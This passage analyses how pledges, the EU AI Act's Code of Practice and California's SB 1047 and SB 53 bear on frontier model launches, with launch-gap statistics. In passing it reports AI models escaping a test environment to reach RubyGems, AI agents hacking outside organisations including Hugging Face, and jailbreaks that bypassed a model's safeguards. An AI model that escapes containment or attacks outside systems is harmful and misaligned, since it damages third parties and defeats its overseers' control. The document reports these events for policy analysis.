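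Under the Code, a company may even submit the report up to 15 business days after launch, in order "to facilitate the placing on the market". This is allowed only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results can come later, so the Office might not receive the evidence for the company's reasons until three weeks after launch.

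### Why this is a condition and not a gate

Measure 4.2 is a release condition because the company writes the risk limits, tests its model against them and decides whether the model passes. If the AI Office does nothing, the launch goes ahead.

The condition is still stricter than the Seoul pledge. A signatory must use measurable risk levels, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and justify the result in writing to an authority that can now investigate it. The Code also has no exception for a company whose rivals have released something equally dangerous, whereas OpenAI's own framework has included one since April 2025. A company could still argue that its model adds little risk because similar models are already available, and the Code tells signatories to gather information about the capabilities of other models.

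Measure 4.1 of the Code may help explain OpenAI's plan to revise its framework after its Astra model reached the top risk level for hacking. The measure requires the risk levels for each such danger to include at least one that the model has not reached. If OpenAI's top level were also the highest it used for the Code, the company would need to add a new level before it could place Astra on the European market. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI gave other reasons for the revision and has a separate document for its European duties.

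Most of the leading American signatories already had their own conditions for halting deployment. For them, Measure 4.2 of the Code mostly restated an existing promise, though it made the promise harder to abandon. The condition was most likely to be new for Mistral, which has trained models above 10^25 operations and had no framework on METR's list. But there is no public sign that Mistral held a model back because of the Code.

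### Signing, refusing and signing in part

Signing the Code changes how a company demonstrates compliance with the Act, but not what the Act requires. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the 26 companies among the first to sign still had to comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, providers of systemic-risk models that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

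The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The protection is limited, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

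A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law. If a company launched a model without deciding whether the risks were acceptable, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to assess and mitigate them. That would probably not be hard. It would be much harder if the company had assessed the risks and the Commission merely thought the company's risk limits were too generous.

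The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it. Kroet reported 26 signatories, and the list comes with no explanation of the difference.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. For release timing, this makes little difference, because xAI accepted the chapter with Measure 4.2 in it.

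Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so it never accepted Measure 4.2. It still has the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, including for any new model above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta's own framework also had a written condition for halting deployment.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is not known to have changed any launch. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act delayed releases, including Meta's, and data protection law could instead explain any European delays. If refusing the Code brings closer scrutiny, the consequences would be more likely to appear now that the Commission can impose penalties.

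### Three start dates

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate companies, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In the meantime, the AI Office received information from companies and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

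Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They include Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, so some of the most capable models of 2025 could go two years without meeting the new duties.

The transition rules gave companies a reason to launch before 2 August 2025, because models that reached the European market before that date had two extra years to comply. There is no evidence that any company hurried a launch for this reason, and the advantage was small because there were no penalties in the first year.

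In 2026, a package of amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in employment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to Article 52 on notification or Article 93 on restricting models.

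### A launch in November 2025

Suppose a signatory plans to launch a new frontier model in Europe on Thursday, 20 November 2025. On Monday, 4 August, it approves a training run that it knows will exceed 10^25 operations.

The provider must notify the Commission by 18 August. If the provider misses that date, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns of the model, but Article 52 does not require the provider to change the launch date.

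The company then has until 15 September, four weeks after the notification, to approve its safety framework under its own procedures. A second deadline falls on 6 November, two weeks before the launch, but the earlier one applies. The company must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days, so by 22 September. An established company probably has a framework already and only needs to update it. A newcomer that overlooked the requirement until 10 November would have to wait until 24 November to launch, even if it could write the framework in a day.

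Testing is the duty most likely to cause a delay. If the final version of the model is ready for testing on 20 October, 20 business days end on 14 November, leaving the company three working days the following week to make its decision. If the model is ready for testing only on 3 November, the 20 days end on 28 November. Had the company otherwise been ready to launch on 20 November, the delay would be:

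28 November − 20 November = 8 days

The company could shorten or avoid this delay by testing earlier versions or reusing results that still apply. It could also decide that its model needs less than 20 days of testing. If it would have tested for four weeks anyway, the Code caused none of the delay.

If the tests show that the model is better at hacking than expected, Measure 4.2 then requires the company to add safeguards until it judges the risk acceptable. Any resulting delay to the launch would count as an effect of the Code only if the company would otherwise have launched without the safeguards.

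The Model Report is due on 20 November. The company can deliver the full version as late as 11 December if it submits an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The Article 53 documents must also be in place at launch, but they need not delay it. In August 2026, AIAL found a training summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public in July. AIAL acknowledges that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna is its base model.

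Other duties continue after launch. If the company learns in January that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send a first report. It must submit an updated Model Report by about 20 May 2026, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due out in less than a month. It must also review its framework by 20 November 2026, or sooner if there is a serious problem.

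If the company had ignored all of this and launched on 20 November without tests or a report, the AI Office could have raised the matter in a compliance dialogue. But in 2025 the Commission could not have fined the company or ordered it to withdraw the model, because its powers to do so began more than eight months after that launch date.

From 2 August 2026, the company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

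It is less clear whether the Commission could fine the company for what it did in 2025, and the Commission's explanation of the transition does not cover this. The Commission would presumably find it easier to punish a failure that continued past 2 August 2026, such as a still-missing training summary, than a report that had arrived late but was complete by then. A company planning a launch in November 2025 therefore had some reason to worry about later enforcement, but much less than if the penalties had already applied.

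### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

*Article 93* (European Commission) gives the Commission its most direct power over a model's availability. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act uses the word "request", but *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as a power to order measures.

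Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. For example, a company could offer to switch off a dangerous feature in Europe. The public might then see a restricted model even though the Commission never formally requested a restriction.

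Experts disagree about whether the Commission can act before a company places a model on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. He said there was no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

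If Gori's doubts are justified, the Commission might be able to remove a model only after its launch, which could be too late for a model with downloadable weights. If the Commission's broader view extends to Article 93, the Commission could perhaps ask a company to hold back a model that had not yet reached Europe. Even then, the company could launch the model unless the Commission acted.

The Commission began using its weaker powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received them. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

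In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Office sent them after AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office had found them insufficient.

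None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December 2026, describes the Commission restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. They describe requests for information, which do not by themselves change a model's availability. A company might still have kept a model or feature out of Europe after a private conversation with the AI Office, and such a case could easily go unreported.

According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Soares mentions no fine for this apparent breach. The incident took place before the enforcement powers began, which may have made a penalty harder to justify.

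Limited staff may also make the Commission slow to use its strongest power. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the necessary legal powers but needed political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. Enforcement is also difficult because a company under investigation can say that it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin.

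## California: the vetoed release ban and the law on publication

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models in this period, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, would have banned companies from releasing dangerous models and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban. It mainly requires companies to publish documents about their models and follow their own safety frameworks.

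### What SB 1047 would have banned

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone cause one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have barred developers from using such a model internally, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

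Before training a model, the vetoed bill would have required the developer to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Within 30 days after release, a senior officer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement reporting the result of that assessment. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

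SB 1047 would have set a condition on releasing a model without requiring anyone to approve the release. The final bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve new regulations, not individual models. If the attorney general did nothing, the launch would have gone ahead.

Unlike the Seoul pledge and the EU's Code, which let companies decide how much risk was acceptable, SB 1047 would have left that decision to a court if the attorney general sued. To judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models.

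The attorney general could have asked for an injunction, a court order that might have stopped a release or ended one already under way. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

The attorney general would still have found it hard to stop a launch beforehand. He would have had a copy of the protocol but probably not the test results, so he might have needed a tip from an employee. The bill protected employees who gave one. After a launch, an injunction could have made a company switch off a model on its own computers, but it could not have recalled published weights. Developers who published weights would also have found the condition hardest to meet, because they had to take reasonable care that copies modified by others caused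 no critical harm either.

### The arguments and the veto

Both sides pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, argued in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that this made the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide. Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

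The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead at "tremendous risk". OpenAI and other large companies argued that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened.

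The worry about delay has some basis in the bill's wording, which set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk". A company that couldn't predict how a court would judge a risk might have tested for longer or held a model back to be safe. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates the ban, which would have applied even to a company that fully followed its policy. But a careful company might have lost little time, since the leading developers already tested their models and had promised in Seoul not to release any above their own risk limits.

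Newsom did not mention the release ban in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Taken at face value, the first objection implies that the law should cover more models. But the law he signed a year later also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and ignores the setting, so these objections can't fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. The lighter burden that the second bill placed on companies probably explains more of the difference.

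### The models of 2025 that the ban might have covered

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would probably have taken effect on 1 January 2025, because California bills ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The financial penalties for harmful violations would have started a year later, but the bill did not delay the release ban or injunctions.

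The vetoed bill would almost certainly have covered Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. A single H100 chip running at 35% of its maximum speed would take about 365 million hours to perform Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That would cost more than $100 million at any price above about 27 cents per chip-hour, and cloud companies charged far more. The bill might also have covered GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, though the estimates of their training compute are less certain.

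So the bill could have put an enforceable condition on several flagship releases of 2025, which none of the measures in force that year did. Of the three developers, xAI seems the most likely to have lost time. That February it published only a draft safety framework, which consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI would have had to assess Grok-3 and record its tests before launch, but nobody outside the company knows whether that would have taken longer than the rest of its preparations.

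### SB 53 and the launch-day report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 shaped SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) described the July draft as a "light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards. But the draft required developers to explain why they were going ahead with any release that would pose a catastrophic risk, and the committee wanted yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law contains neither requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law.

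The law's central duty on release is to publish a transparency report by the time a company deploys a new frontier model, or an older one that it has "substantially modified" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy). A smaller developer's report can be minimal, giving only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

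A company can therefore comply by publishing its system card at launch. The law delays a launch only if the model is ready before the card. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came about three weeks after the model. If SB 53 had been in force and the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, Google would have had to finish the card sooner, launch up to three weeks later, or break the law. Calling the model experimental would not have helped, because the law has no exception for experimental releases.

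Since access for evaluation does not count as deployment, a company can give the British institute access to an unreleased model for months without publishing anything. If the company first releases the model as a preview for selected customers, the report is due when the preview begins.

The meaning of "substantially modified" is less clear, and the law requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides this. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, and if the model was above the threshold,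 Google published its report seven days late. The evidence is circumstantial, and Google said it had run additional safety evaluations before the launch.

The duty to publish is also weaker for smaller companies because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue could publish nothing and face no penalty under the law.

### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

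Large developers must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which a model can't be released, but if a company's framework sets one, releasing a model that exceeds it breaks the law.

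In August 2025, just before SB 53 passed, xAI published a framework that set a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody could penalise xAI for this in 2025. If it did the same today with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the limit was in the framework it uses for SB 53, the attorney general could sue.

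The law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes it riskier for a company to skip a safeguard without saying so.

A company can get around the duty in several ways. It can write a framework that commits it to very little. Gallagher criticises the separate framework that Anthropic published for SB 53 because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It could apparently change a release limit on 1 March, launch a model on 2 March and publish the change by 31 March.

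The penalty is also small. Only the attorney general can seek it, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Even a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that in a day. Several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine would do little to deter a company that expected a large profit from launching on time.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
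|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed, unless the company's framework forbids it |
| Risk assessment before release | Required | Required only if the framework promises one |
| Report on the model's risks | To the attorney general, up to 30 days after release | To the public, by the time of release |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
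| Court order against a release | Available to the attorney general | Not among the listed remedies |
| Maximum penalty on developers for safety violations | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, which relies on companies to design their own safety practices, as a way to generate evidence about risks for later policy. The law's defenders don't claim that it controls releases.

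SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it covered no release from 2023 to 2025. Companies prepared for it, and Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before that date, but there is no sign that any of them rescheduled a launch because of the law.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not sure that the model had reached that level, but it passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model before putting safeguards in place.

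OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a two-stage monitor on conversations, and made frequent users of the riskier hacking abilities verify their identity. The framework therefore seems to have affected the terms of the release. SB 53 contributed little to this, because OpenAI had already built a similar monitor for biological risks in 2025, before the law existed.

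The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, in breach of both its framework and SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy.

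OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It monitored the model inside the company only after the fact, and said this would not have been adequate if the stricter safeguards had applied. OpenAI's defence therefore depends almost entirely on its reading of the framework and its estimate of the model's autonomy.

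The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The critics seem right that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the launch, since SB 53 allowed it to amend the framework and doing so would have taken almost no effort.

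It is less clear that the law, on the critics' reading, would have delayed the release. In its explanation, OpenAI treats the missing safeguards as a condition on using the model inside the company. To comply on the critics' reading, OpenAI might have had to restrict its staff's use of the model or build better monitoring, while the public launch went ahead on the same day. The dispute also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex having been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither side gave a figure in Nolan's account.

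If the case reached a court, the ambiguity would help OpenAI against a charge of making false statements, because the ban on false statements excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework has no such excuse. The court would have to interpret the framework, which OpenAI wrote.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No lawsuit or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had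 properly implemented the same safeguards. By then OpenAI had a separate document explaining its compliance with California's law, so a new case might depend on different wording.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also illustrates the difference between the two California bills. Hired testers found six "universal jailbreaks", tricks that consistently got prohibited answers past one of the model's main safeguards. The British institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged its testers' findings "not blocking" and launched the model. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day, and the system card went into considerable detail.

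### State enforcement after the Hugging Face hack

The Hugging Face hack involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so SB 53's deployment duties did not apply. According to Pho, the state also said the incident fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reports. Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September 2026 he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

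Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models "either during model testing and development" or once the models are in use. If he holds OpenAI to that, companies may have to take more care well before a launch. But a subpoena only compels OpenAI to hand over information, and there is no public sign that the investigation has delayed a model.

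In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. These changes would not have limited releases either. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent checks and emergency shutdowns. As of 17 November, Moses found no California law that set a safety standard a frontier model had to meet before release.

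New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

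## What the launch dates show

Between March 2023 and December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released flagship models increasingly often while governments added measures. If the measures had slowed releases, one would expect launches to become less frequent. But this is weak evidence, because the time between launches varies so much that a delay of several weeks could easily go unnoticed.

### Which launches count

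OpenAI and Anthropic are good test cases because both accepted the White House, Bletchley and Seoul pledges and signed the EU's full Code of Practice.

A launch counts if the company released a new general-purpose model at the top of its range, either overall or for hard reasoning problems. The launch date is when people outside the company first got access, even to a preview. Smaller models, specialised models, updates that kept the same name, and versions that differ only in using more computing power per answer, such as o3-pro, don't count. Epoch AI's ranking by training compute is more objective, but it could exclude a flagship like GPT-5, which took less compute to train than its predecessor.

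Willison (2023) dates the announcement of GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the day each later model reached its API. For Anthropic, ScriptByAI dates the first three models, and the company's separate *Release Notes* for the API and the Claude apps date the next two. Green, in *The Governance Crisis*, gives only the month for Claude Opus 4.1 and places Claude Opus 4.5 in the second half of November, so the table shows ranges for those gaps.

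| Model | Developer | Release | Days since the developer's previous flagship | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | – | None |
| Claude | Anthropic | 14 March 2023 | – | None |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 119 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | 237 | White House and Bletchley pledges, executive order |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 237 | White House and Bletchley pledges, executive order |
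| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 189 | White House and Bletchley pledges, executive order |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 108 | All three sets of pledges, executive order |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 122 | All three sets of pledges, executive order |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 249 | All three sets of pledges |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 168 | All three sets of pledges |
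| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 48 | All three sets of pledges |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 87 | All three sets of pledges |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 113 | All three sets of pledges, EU duties |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | 71–101 | All three sets of pledges, EU duties |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 November 2025 | 98 | All three sets of pledges, EU duties |
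| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Late November 2025 | 78–121 | All three sets of pledges, EU duties |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 28 | All three sets of pledges, EU duties |

A measure could be in force without covering the model. The executive order, for instance, probably covered none of the models released under it.

### The gaps before and after each measure

The next table gives the average gap in days before and after each measure, with the number of gaps in brackets. A gap belongs to the period in which it ended, because a measure can only delay a launch that hasn't happened yet.

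| Measure | OpenAI before | OpenAI after | Anthropic before | Anthropic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Bletchley pledges, executive order (July to November 2023) | – | 125 (8) | 119 (1) | 145 (6) |
| Seoul pledge (May 2024) | 213 (2) | 96 (6) | 178 (2) | 126 (5) |
| EU duties (August 2025) | 153 (5) | 80 (3) | 160 (5) | 93 (2) |

The average gaps between launches fell after the Seoul pledge and again after the EU duties began. The only increase is Anthropic's in the first row, where the "before" figure is based on a single gap.

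The 2023 measures came too early for a useful comparison. OpenAI had launched only one flagship in the period before the first measure, and measuring a gap between launches requires at least two. Neither company released a flagship between the White House pledges in July and the Bletchley summit in November, so the dates also can't separate the effects of the pledges from those of the executive order.

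Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek might show a different pattern. Google took about eight months to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Gemini 3 in November, and the EU duties began during that time. The gap might be a sign of a slowdown, though OpenAI and Anthropic launched more quickly under the same duties. Meta and DeepSeek would be useful for comparison because Meta refused to sign the EU's Code and DeepSeek joined none of the pledges. If gaps between launches grew at the companies that signed but not at those two, that would be better evidence of an effect than any average for the signatories alone.

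### How large a delay would have to be

Suppose gaps normally vary with a standard deviation of 60 days, and there are eight gaps before a measure and eight after it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between the two averages, is:

60 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 30 days

As a rule of thumb, a difference needs to be about twice the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In this example, that is about 60 days, so a three-week increase in the average gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

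The real figures are worse. The calculation below compares the gaps before and after the EU duties began and assumes that they vary equally in both periods.

| | Standard deviation before | Gaps before and after | Standard error | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72 days | 5 and 3 | 53 days | About 105 days |
| Anthropic | 77 days | 5 and 2 | 64 days | About 130 days |
| Both together | 70 days | 10 and 5 | 38 days | About 77 days |

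Even with both companies combined, the average gap between releases would have to change by about 11 weeks to be distinguishable from chance. It fell by about 10 weeks, from 156 days to 85, so chance could explain nearly all of the acceleration. With so few gaps, the rule of thumb also sets this threshold somewhat too low.

More basically, if a measure delays every launch by the same amount, most of the gaps don't change. Suppose a new testing duty makes each OpenAI launch from August 2025 onwards 30 days late. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 grows by 30 days. But because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are equally late, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the next one. The average of the three gaps rises by only 10 days. To raise the average by the 105 days needed, the duty would have to delay each of these launches by about 315 days.

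This assumes that a company works on several models at once. If it had to finish one model before starting the next, each delay would push back all the later work and every gap would grow. OpenAI seems closer to the first case. Its executives told reporters in December 2025 that it was developing several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

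The time from the end of training to launch would be better evidence, because a testing duty that delayed launches would lengthen it, but companies rarely publish it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release and before any of the government measures existed. GPT-4.5 took about five months, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of when its training ended. These figures suggest that the gap did not lengthen, but they cover only two models, and the one for GPT-4.5 is rough.

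### Launches close to a start date

Another test is whether companies launched models just before a new duty began, as they would try to do if they wanted to avoid it. That pattern could be visible even when averages show no effect.

The clearest case is 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began. Models already on the European market by then had two more years to comply. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, so all three missed the cutoff. If OpenAI had cared much about the extra two years, it would presumably have tried to launch at least one of them a week earlier. The timing suggests that OpenAI either did not expect the duties to be much of a burden or could not have been ready in time.

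xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all released flagship models in February 2025, just after the executive order ended. The timing is not a sign that the order had been delaying these releases, because the order had required nothing at launch.

The busiest period came after the EU duties began. According to Green, xAI released Grok 4.1, Google Gemini 3, Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI GPT-5.2 within 25 days, from 17 November to 11 December 2025. Each company called its model its most powerful yet. All four had signed the Code's safety chapter, which sets a condition on release.

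The cluster shows that the Code did not prevent several companies from launching powerful models at almost the same time, but it doesn't rule out that the Code delayed them. If the Code had delayed each of the four models by two weeks, they would still have come out within 25 days of one another.

GPT-5.2 is the most informative of the four because it came out only 28 days after GPT-5.1. That gap contains 20 weekdays, the Code's example of adequate testing time. So if OpenAI spent that long testing the finished GPT-5.2, testing must have begun around when it released GPT-5.1. This is possible, since its executives said they had worked on the model for "many months". The Code also allows shorter tests and tests of earlier versions.

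### Competition, compute and what counts as a new model

Competition may have affected GPT-5.2's release date more than any government did. According to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed, Sam Altman responded to Gemini 3 by declaring a "code red" in early December, pausing less important projects and moving staff to speed up GPT-5.2. OpenAI's executives denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3. Both accounts could be true if the model was already well advanced and OpenAI only brought its launch forward.

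Competition between companies makes the launch dates harder to interpret. A company in a race might shorten the rest of its preparations by more than a new duty adds, and so release its models sooner despite the duty. But a race also makes the duty more likely to delay a launch, because the required tests take as long as before while the model is otherwise ready earlier. GPT-5.2 was a good candidate for a delay caused by the Code in 2025, but there is no public sign that the Code delayed it.

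Computing power can affect both when a model launches and how much people can use it afterward. Companies can produce a new version faster by further training an existing model than by starting from scratch, so the gaps between launches may shrink when companies rely more on further training. A shortage of chips can also limit a launch. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" when it released GPT-4. It put developers on a waitlist for the API and capped how much ChatGPT subscribers could use the model. To people on the waitlist, this would have looked much like a restricted release.

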